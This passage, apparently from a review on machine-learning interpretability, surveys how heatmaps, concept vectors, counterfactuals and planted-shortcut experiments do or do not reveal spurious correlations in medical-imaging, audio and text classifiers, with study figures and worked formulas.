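The same paper introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. The software first shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and then measures how similar each pair is. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common measure:

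sij = exp( −‖hi − hj‖² / 2σ² )

Here hi and hj are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers, and σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. Identical heatmaps score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The software puts the scores in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding each heatmap's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, L would have four eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups overlap slightly, so the analyst looks for a large jump in the eigenvalues, sorted from smallest to largest. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups, and a standard clustering algorithm then assigns each heatmap to a group.

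SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. It relied on the source tag in the other two, one made up of portrait-oriented photographs and the other of landscape-oriented ones.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, whose horse heatmaps had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the software pads the edges of images that aren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

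A person still has to work out what each group has in common and whether it is a legitimate basis for the prediction. Because the similarity measure compares heatmaps position by position, heatmaps that highlight the same object in different places can end up in different groups. A cue found in only a few images may not form a group, and Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very small groups.

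### Which hospital took the X-ray

Testing a pneumonia model on X-rays from another hospital revealed the problem, and heatmaps helped to explain it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

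The higher figure was misleading because identifying the hospital was often enough to rank a pair of images correctly. AUC compares images with pneumonia to images without it, and in most pairs from the combined test set, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one, and the network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It therefore did no worse in Indiana than within the hospitals whose images it was trained on.

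Zech and colleagues then deliberately varied the pneumonia rates in samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two training hospitals, keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the held-out images but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The imbalance inflated the AUC on the held-out images and probably made the network worse elsewhere, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because the data contained only 39 images with pneumonia.

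The heatmaps came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each and found that an average of 35.7 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side. The pneumonia network could have used any of these signals, but the heatmaps do not show which ones it used.

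A network could identify which department of Mount Sinai had taken a portable X-ray. It correctly classified all 6,254 test images from the inpatient wards and the emergency department, where the pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%. The researchers later learned that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. They noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

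### Counterfactual images and covid-19

Many early models for detecting covid-19 were trained on data with an even stronger link between disease and source, because all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. They also built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images.

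Models trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset. Simpler models had the same problem. So did models tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so differences in labelling are unlikely to be the cause.

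External testing showed that the models failed, but not why. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the image edges and the diaphragm. DeGrave and colleagues generated counterfactual images to find further differences. A counterfactual is an input changed in a chosen way, or just enough to flip the prediction, to show what the model responds to.

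They used CycleGAN, which learns from two collections of images without needing matched pairs. One network, G, alters negative X-rays to resemble positive ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish the altered images from real ones, and G and F learn to make this harder. Training also penalizes differences between F(G(x)) and the original image x. This discourages G from turning the X-ray into one of a different patient, because F has to be able to recover the original.

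Comparing X-rays with their altered versions showed that G and F had made the lungs cloudier or clearer. Cloudiness is a genuine sign of covid-19, but G and F had also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. CycleGAN learns what distinguishes the two collections, whether or not a particular classifier uses it. The researchers therefore gave the altered images to their classifiers, which reliably predicted the new class. The classifiers must have responded to at least one of the changes, but this test could not identify which, because each image had several. Training CycleGAN is also slow, taking about a week on one graphics card, compared with five hours for a classifier.

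Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of covid-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell about 280-fold for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

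The explanations also raised doubts about the models' remaining performance on the external data. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. In images from new hospitals, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. A model could use any of these as a shortcut and still do well in an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of covid-19, although they did not measure the share directly.

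### Cues with no location

Tags, markers and shoulders occupy a particular part of an image, but blur, a colour cast or a scanner's processing style can affect every pixel. *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects that a heatmap can locate, such as rulers and plasters in photographs of skin, from slight shifts in colour or brightness, which have no location.

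Heatmaps tend to miss these shifts because they spread the relevance over the whole image. Zech and colleagues' network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total. Suppose that half of a network's score comes from a tag covering 300 pixels and half from the overall brightness. If LRP divided each half evenly among the pixels involved, each pixel in the tag would receive about 0.17% of the total score for the tag, but each pixel in the image would receive only 0.001% for the brightness. The tag would be more than 160 times as prominent, although the two cues contributed equally. On a colour scale chosen to show the tag, the rest of the image would look blank.

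Diffuse cues can also overlap with legitimate evidence. Sharpness is easiest to measure at edges, and many of the edges in a chest X-ray belong to the ribs and lungs. If a model relied on sharpness, its heatmap could therefore highlight the areas a radiologist would examine and look reassuring. Delzer and Bender note that overlapping cues such as background texture and colour cast are hard to tell apart in a heatmap. They suggest applying SpRAy to attributions from a deeper layer of the network, where different units may respond to different cues. Software can still group these attributions even though people cannot read them as pictures.

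Developers can also look for a diffuse cue in the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of cue. If a detector's output distinguishes covid-positive from covid-negative X-rays, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, then a model trained on that dataset could learn the cue as a shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test does not show whether any particular model trained on COVIDx has learned these shortcuts.

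### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues developed a way to test for a cue that has no particular location in an image, if someone can supply examples of it. The analyst collects images that show the concept, such as stripes or blur, and a set of random images. For some concepts, 30 pictures were enough. The software runs both sets through the trained network, records the activations at one layer and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary between the two sets. It is a concept direction, meaning a direction in the network's internal activations that stands for a property people can recognise.

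The next step is to measure whether moving an image's activations in that direction would raise the score for a class:

S(x) = ∇hk(x) · v

The gradient is with respect to the activations of the chosen layer, not the pixels. If the layer had only two units, a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) and a vector of (0.6, 0.8) would give S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so adding more of the concept would slightly raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which S is positive. If stripes raised the zebra score for 90 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score would be 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every image gets the highest possible score.

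Kim and colleagues found that, in widely used image classifiers, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and a racial category was relevant to "ping-pong ball". They also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, on a five-point scale. A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with moderate disease had a fairly high relevance score for the mild grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor advising the researchers said she would want the model to give that sign less weight for mild cases.

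The classifier will find some direction even if the analyst's examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images. They accept a concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

A vector can also stand for the wrong concept. If most of the blurred X-rays also show pneumonia, the direction for "blurred" will partly represent pneumonia. Delzer and Bender therefore take all the examples from the same class. Pahde and colleagues point out that the direction that best separates two sets of activations can also be influenced by unrelated variation in the data. They recommend dividing the covariance between the activations and the concept label by the variance of the label. For a yes-or-no label, this is the average activation of images with the concept minus the average of those without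 it.

The main limitation for finding unknown shortcuts is that someone has to suggest the concept. Some methods extract directions from the activations automatically, but Pahde and colleagues caution that a person must still interpret them and that perhaps none of them corresponds to the spurious feature. A vector is more useful once a reviewer has found a few suspicious images, because software can then help people find more by ranking the remaining images in the dataset by how strongly their activations point in the same direction.

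### Scoring regions across a dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OSCAR, which combines heatmaps into a measure of shortcut use for a whole dataset. It tests whether a model relies on a specified attribute, such as the patient's sex, even when people cannot see how the attribute affects the image. For sex, it requires three models: the one being tested, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to predict sex.

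The software makes heatmaps for all three models on the same test images and divides each heatmap into regions. It ranks the regions by their average attribution and takes each region's median rank across the images. If the model under examination uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor. But both models might also rank the centre of the chest highly for ordinary reasons. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the similarity that each ranking shares with the balanced model:

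ρ = (rTS − rTB rSB) / √[(1 − rTB²)(1 − rSB²)]

T is the model under examination, S the sex predictor and B the balanced model, and each r is the correlation between two rankings. If T and S each had a correlation of 0.7 with B and 0.5 with each other, the partial correlation would be only 0.02, which is no evidence of a shortcut. Multiplying what remains of T's and S's rankings after removing the part explained by B, region by region, gives a map of the regions that contribute most to the partial correlation.

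Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on models they had trained to learn shortcuts. In 10,000 chest X-rays, they made fluid around the lungs almost perfectly predictable from sex, with only 25 images for each of the two combinations that broke the pattern. They did the same with hair colour and gender in photographs of faces. The partial correlations were 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces. As the researchers added more exceptions to the training data, the correlations fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. They take this difference as a sign that the cues for gender are concentrated in parts of the face, while those for sex are spread across the X-ray.

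They also found that a network can contain information about sex without depending on it much. A simple classifier predicted sex from the internal features of the balanced X-ray model almost as well (AUC 0.91) as from those of the heavily skewed model (AUC 0.92).

Achara and colleagues tested the maps by reducing the influence of regions associated with the shortcut and increasing that of regions associated with the task. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by combining class and spurious feature. For one type of network, it rose from 21% to 75% on faces but only from 26% to 30% on X-rays, and for another type it fell slightly on X-rays. A map of regions seems less useful when the cue is spread across the whole image. OSCAR also needs images that line up with one another and a label for the attribute, so it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has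 labeled.

### Recurring concepts in sound

Audio presents the same difficulty as images, because a single sample of a sound wave means nothing by itself. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (September 2026), Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes turn explanations of individual recordings into a short list of concepts for each class. They divide a recording into 100-millisecond segments, silence different combinations of them and record how the classifier's output changes. They then train a second model to predict these changes and use it to identify the segments that matter most. They keep the top 10% of segments and silence the rest.

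Six audio-language models then describe what remains. For each of the six, a language model reads the descriptions of 30 recordings per class and proposes five concepts that recur in that class but not in the others. A concept stays on the final list if it is proposed from the descriptions of at least three of the six audio-language models. The method needs no access to the classifier's internals, and nobody has to name the concepts in advance.

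Bolaños and colleagues tested it on five pairs of sounds that occur together in real recordings, such as applause with laughter and flowing liquid with a woman's speech. For each pair, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the target sound always came with its companion, and another on recordings without the companion. Four of the five classifiers trained with the companion learned to rely on it. For the liquid classifier, recall averaged over target and non-target recordings fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent.

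The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquid. The fifth pair, dogs and clocks, served as a control. Its classifier had not learned to rely on the clocks, and no clock-related concept appeared. Some descriptions were wrong, including "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a small dog. Silencing a segment removes every sound in it, so when laughter and applause overlap, the method cannot determine which one the classifier used.

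It did not name one shortcut, the wind in recordings of birds, which appeared only as "continuous sound". Wind can run through a whole recording, much as a colour cast covers a whole image, so picking out the most important segments does little to isolate it. Someone who listened to the recordings could recognise the wind, and the vague description would at least give them a reason to listen.

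## Whether explanations reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected

In most published successes, the shortcut was easy to recognise once an explanation pointed to it, or the researchers already had a reason to look for it. For example, a source tag is clearly not part of a horse, and the asthma effect had appeared in a list of readable rules two decades before Caruana and colleagues plotted it. The blue padding in aeroplane pictures and the misplaced readmission window in Glasgow are among the exceptions. But published successes can't show how often explanations fail, because a shortcut that everyone misses is never reported. Researchers have therefore planted shortcuts in training data, so that they know what a good explanation should reveal.

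### Planting a tag, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images. They ran experiments to test whether explanations would alert her.

The researchers trained neural networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays and naming dog breeds. For some of the networks, they added an artefact (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

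A network may not learn a cue just because the training data contain it, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a spurious score:

SC = P( f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the cue, x + c is the same image with the cue added, f gives the predicted class and j is the class that the cue marked in training. If a network assigns 100 untagged hand X-rays to other classes, and adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. A network counted as reliant on the cue if it scored above 0.85, while a normal network had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues. The results therefore cover only very strong reliance or almost none, whereas a real model may rely on a shortcut to an intermediate degree.

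### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

The researchers tested four kinds of heatmap. The first shows plain gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up along a path from a blank image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works back through the network. They compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for the tag in hand X-rays follow.

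| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cue: reliant network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown cue: reliant and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: reliant and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
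| False alarm: normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that heatmaps do highlight the tag if the engineer knows what to test. She has to choose images that contain the tag and compute the attribution for the class that the tag marked.

In the second row, the engineer has only untagged images, and a high score means that the reliant network's heatmaps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag. Guided backpropagation's high score supports this directly, but the other three scores are low, so those heatmaps did differ between reliant and normal networks. That difference probably wouldn't help the engineer, who has no normal network to compare hers with. The table also has no score comparing two normal networks, whose heatmaps might differ just as much.

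The last row may be the most troubling, because the heatmaps marked the tag in networks that hardly used it. Scores for the match with the tag were 0.41 to 0.63 for knees and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. For plain gradients on dogs, the match was even slightly closer in normal networks (0.76) than in networks that relied on the tag (0.71). So an engineer who sees a bright tag can't conclude that the network depends on it. Guided backpropagation was the best method at marking a known tag in the X-rays, but it also gave the most false alarms. This fits earlier findings that methods of its type produce much the same heatmap whatever the network's upper layers have learned.

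Heatmaps did much worse when the spurious feature was blur. Across all methods and tasks, heatmaps from networks that relied on blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.35 to the correct map, even on blurred images.

When the researchers tested for each shortcut, concept activation vectors detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. They also gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested only legitimate concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores of networks that relied on a shortcut did not differ significantly from those of normal networks. Another method, which cuts images into segments to find concepts automatically, isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

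A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, the list for a network that relied on the tag had more tagged training images near the top. This could reveal the shortcut, but only to someone who thought to start with a tagged image.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. Each participant saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation.

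Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the reliant model a median rating of 4. Each type of explanation lowered this to 3, but people still did not reject the model. The ranking of training images also lowered the normal model's rating from 4 to 3, so it did not help people tell the two apart. People who were warned still gave the reliant model a median of 4 with no explanation, and 3 with SmoothGrad or the training images. Only those who saw concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

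About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. Experienced auditors might do better. But the warned group knew what kind of problem to look for, and two of the three explanation types still did not lead them to reject the model.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the heatmap similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues used to measure success are hard to interpret and can't be compared with scores for other types of explanation. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, close to the 1.000 of ideal heatmaps.

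They replace the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they train 100 networks that rely on it and 100 that don't. The classifier sees explanations from 70 networks of each kind, with labels, and learns to tell which kind each explanation came from. They then test it on new images and the remaining 60 networks. In theory, the classifier's loss approaches

1 − D(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of explanations from reliant and normal networks, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The classifiers were rarely accurate enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report their accuracy instead, with 0.5 as chance.

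Cardozo and colleagues used two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. The artefacts were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. When given heatmaps, the classifier correctly identified the kind of network they came from 72% to 83% of the time in one collection and at least 98% of the time in the other. It did less well with extracted concepts, at 57% to 74%. In the second collection, it could identify the kind of network even from heatmaps for images that did not contain the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class. The researchers could see nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person do the same.

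This is a good answer to anyone who thinks explanations contain no information about unknown shortcuts, but it doesn't help the engineer with the knee model. The classifier learned from labelled examples of the same artefact, so the people who built it already knew what they were looking for. To use this method, the engineer would need to suspect the tag, train many networks with and without it, and then examine their explanations. If she already suspected the tag, she could add it to some images and see whether the predictions changed. A classifier trained on squares and tested on noise would be closer to her problem.

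### Planted words in text

A developer may suspect a general kind of shortcut without knowing the particular one. For example, classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive can learn to rely on a rating such as "7 / 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A developer might guess that a few words determine the output and use attributions to find out which ones.

Whether an explanation reveals an unsuspected shortcut depends heavily on the method used. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a review in which one common method ranks the word "eastwood" as the most important and two others rank it as the least important. The paper proposes a way to test the fidelity of such methods, which is how closely their explanations match what the model uses.

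The developer first chooses a type of shortcut. Bastings and colleagues tried a single made-up word that determines the label, a word that does so only if a second word is also present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. They inserted these words into copies of real texts, changed the labels to fit the rule and added the copies to the original data, which made each dataset 20% larger. On a test set where only the planted words predicted the label, networks trained on the mixture were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained on the original data alone were at chance. The accurate networks must therefore have been using the planted words, and a good explanation should rank those words at the top.

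The main measure is precision:

p = (1/N) Σ |top-k words ∩ planted words| / k

N is the number of texts and k is the number of planted words in each. If a text has two planted words and a method ranks only one of them in its top two, the method scores 0.5 for that text.

The tests covered two types of network, BERT and the older LSTM, on three datasets. Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, and each number has its own gradient. For BERT, ranking words by the square root of the sum of their squared gradients gave a precision of 0.87 to 1.00 in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. For the LSTM, the same method scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on two-word shortcuts. Multiplying the gradients by the input instead gave the LSTM a perfect score on single-word shortcuts, but only 0.35 on one of the two-word shortcuts in long reviews. On BERT, this second method never exceeded 0.59.

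The method of combining each word's gradients into a score also had a large effect. When the researchers averaged the gradients for BERT instead of taking the vector length, precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46. A likely reason is that positive and negative gradients cancel. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 have a length of about 4.2 but an average of zero. Another team, working at the same time, had found planted single words only 12% to 13% of the time, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this to its use of averages. A developer who got such a result could wrongly conclude that attributions don't work, or that the model has no shortcut, when the problem is the one line of code that averages the gradients.

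The protocol lets developers pick a suitable method before they examine a real model. But high precision only means that the right words are at the top of the list. Anyone would notice the made-up words, whereas an ordinary word such as "not" might look like a sensible reason for a negative label. Bastings and colleagues also doubt that people could work out even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

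### Clinicians shown a biased model

Regulators have suggested that explanations could help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

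Each clinician first judged two patients without help, to set a baseline. They then judged six more with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps came from a network that was trained to predict age but that the researchers presented as a pneumonia model.

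Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The 2.3-point difference between the biased models with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would offset less than two-thirds of the 11.3-point loss.

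Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. The study took place online, its participants were younger than average, and other clinicians might understand heatmaps better. The result differs from the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, where the heatmap itself was misleading. Here the heatmap correctly showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, and clinicians still followed the model's advice.

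The trial is strong evidence against treating bedside explanations as a safeguard, but weak evidence about whether a developer would have found the bias in an audit. A clinician has to make a decision about one patient with the prediction already on the screen, while a developer can compare hundreds of heatmaps, edit an image to see what changes, and delay the release if something looks wrong. A bright collarbone in one heatmap could be a quirk, but the same pattern in 200 would be hard to dismiss.

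Explanations of drug recommendations may have little effect on doctors either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients on a computer. A model's suggestion strongly influenced their choices, but adding a simple list of important features did not increase its influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also did not match how much the explanations changed their prescriptions, so asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is a poor way to measure its effect on their decisions.

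### Which explanations help in medical imaging

Many studies still rely on clinicians' opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. Of the 33 that measured trust explicitly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured the effect on decisions, 23 reported a benefit.

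Better-designed studies of heatmaps were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons had an accuracy of 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes they made because of the heatmaps were for the worse. In another, 45 emergency doctors used a model with heatmaps during routine work and did not change their diagnoses.

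Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians went along with the model 86% of the time, even on cases where researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations that encouraged clinicians to compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

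Ud Din and colleagues consider such examples, and explanations in terms of medical concepts, more promising than heatmaps, but the evidence is still thin. The two positive safety studies had 10 and 16 participants, and the largest study in favour of counterfactual images tested 118 non-experts. The reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Recognising that one prediction is wrong is also easier than working out that a model relies on a shortcut, which may produce many correct predictions too.

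### Combining detectors

Developers can run many detectors and act only when most of them agree. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 methods in one software package and test 13 of them. These work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes to represent each image. They look for information about an attribute, such as the patient's sex, beyond what the diagnosis would explain:

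I(E; A | Y) > 0

E stands for the embeddings, A for the attribute and Y for the diagnosis. I is the conditional mutual information, which is zero if the embeddings contain no further information about the attribute once the diagnosis is known.

Cajas and colleagues first simulated embeddings for two groups, with either a known difference between them or none, and ran 12 of the detectors on them. When there was no difference, three detectors still flagged one every time. Requiring at least seven of the 12 to agree removed all the false alarms. Four other detectors never flagged a difference in the simulated data, so this rule in effect required agreement from four of the remaining five. The rule missed the weakest planted difference, which only five of the 12 detectors flagged.

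The raw counts make the results on real chest X-rays look clearer than they were. In one collection, six to eight of the 13 detectors flagged sex, depending on the network. Three of the 13 always raise an alarm, and without them the count was three to five out of ten. For race and age it was three or four out of ten, and in a second collection only two. Even these counts may be too high. Another detector, which looks for frequency patterns, was among those that flagged the X-rays most often, but it also raised false alarms every time on simulated embeddings with 512 dimensions.

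Agreement between detectors can reduce false alarms, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem with the knee model. Cajas and colleagues caution that a model doesn't necessarily use the information in its embeddings. The software also needs a label for every attribute it tests. If a hospital had never recorded which X-rays carried a tag, its developers could run all 13 detectors without testing for the tag.

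## How often explanations uncover spurious features in practice

Experiments with planted shortcuts measure how well explanations work on models whose faults the researchers already know. They don't measure how many models in use have such faults, or how many developers look for them. Four rates are easy to confuse: how often models contain a spurious feature, how often developers run explanations, how often those explanations reveal a problem, and how often developers then change the model.

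Suppose that a hospital group uses 200 models, of which 80 rely on a spurious feature. Its developers run explanations on 40 of the 200, and 16 of those 40 have the fault. The explanations expose it in six models, and the developers correct four. In this invented group, 40% of the models contain a spurious feature, developers explain 20% of the models, explanations reveal a problem in 15% of the models they are run on, and developers correct 67% of the problems they find. Multiplying the last three rates gives the share of all models that explanations helped to correct:

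0.20 × 0.15 × 0.67 ≈ 0.02

That is four models in 200, or 5% of the faulty ones. The planted-shortcut experiments instead estimate the share of faulty models that explanations expose, which is 6 out of 16 here.

### Models that contain a spurious feature

The clearest clinical figures concern leakage. Hospitals assign each admission diagnosis codes from the International Classification of Diseases, which they use for billing and finalise only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using the records of 180,640 patients in MIMIC, the Boston database. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, boosted trees 0.973 and a random forest 0.971. Published models that used the same data with many additional measurements scored lower.

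The most influential codes in the logistic model included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. A warning based on a code for brain death comes too late to help the patient. One less obvious code, for a superficial injury to the cornea, ranked 17th in the boosted trees, perhaps because doctors take the time to record minor problems when a patient is stable.

To find out how common the practice is, Ramadan and colleagues went down a list of papers ranked by citations per year until they had 100 that built prediction models from MIMIC. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used the codes as inputs. According to the documentation for both versions of the database, the codes are generated after discharge.

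The 40.2% is the share of studies that gave their models leaked information, whether or not the models depended on it. The researchers counted inputs by reading the papers and did not examine the models. Some codes also describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors would usually have known about from earlier visits. But the count covers only one kind of leak, so the share of these studies with some spurious feature could be higher. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse in studies of private hospital data, where outsiders can't check the code.

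For images, the best counts come from ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for what they call harmful spurious features, which are enough to trigger a class when the object itself is absent. A bird feeder with no bird, for instance, makes several models answer "hummingbird". The researchers split a network's score for class k into separate contributions:

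fk(x) = Σl αl(x) + constant

Each αl comes from one principal component, a direction in which the network's internal features vary among the training images of that class. The component for bird feeders is strong in the roughly 15% of hummingbird pictures where a feeder is visible. For each of the 128 components with the most variation, the software starts from a plain grey image and alters it to maximize αl. It keeps the ten components whose altered images the network assigns to the class most confidently.

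For each component, a person then looks at the altered image, the five training images with the largest αl, and heatmaps for all six. If they consistently show something other than the object, the component counts as spurious. One researcher labelled all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours and found 337 spurious components, of which a second researcher kept 322 after checking them.

Two earlier searches used a looser criterion. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) and its extension, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), asked crowd workers to judge the five most important internal features for each class. According to Neuhaus and colleagues, the main test was whether the heatmap lay mostly off the object, so a feature could count as spurious even if it could not make the model predict the class by itself.

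| Search | Classes examined | Features inspected per class | Judged spurious | Classes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Salient ImageNet* | 232 | 5 | 160 (13.8%) | 93 (40.1%) |
| *Core Risk Minimization*, including the 232 classes above | 1,000 | 5 | 630 (12.6%) | 357 (35.7%) |
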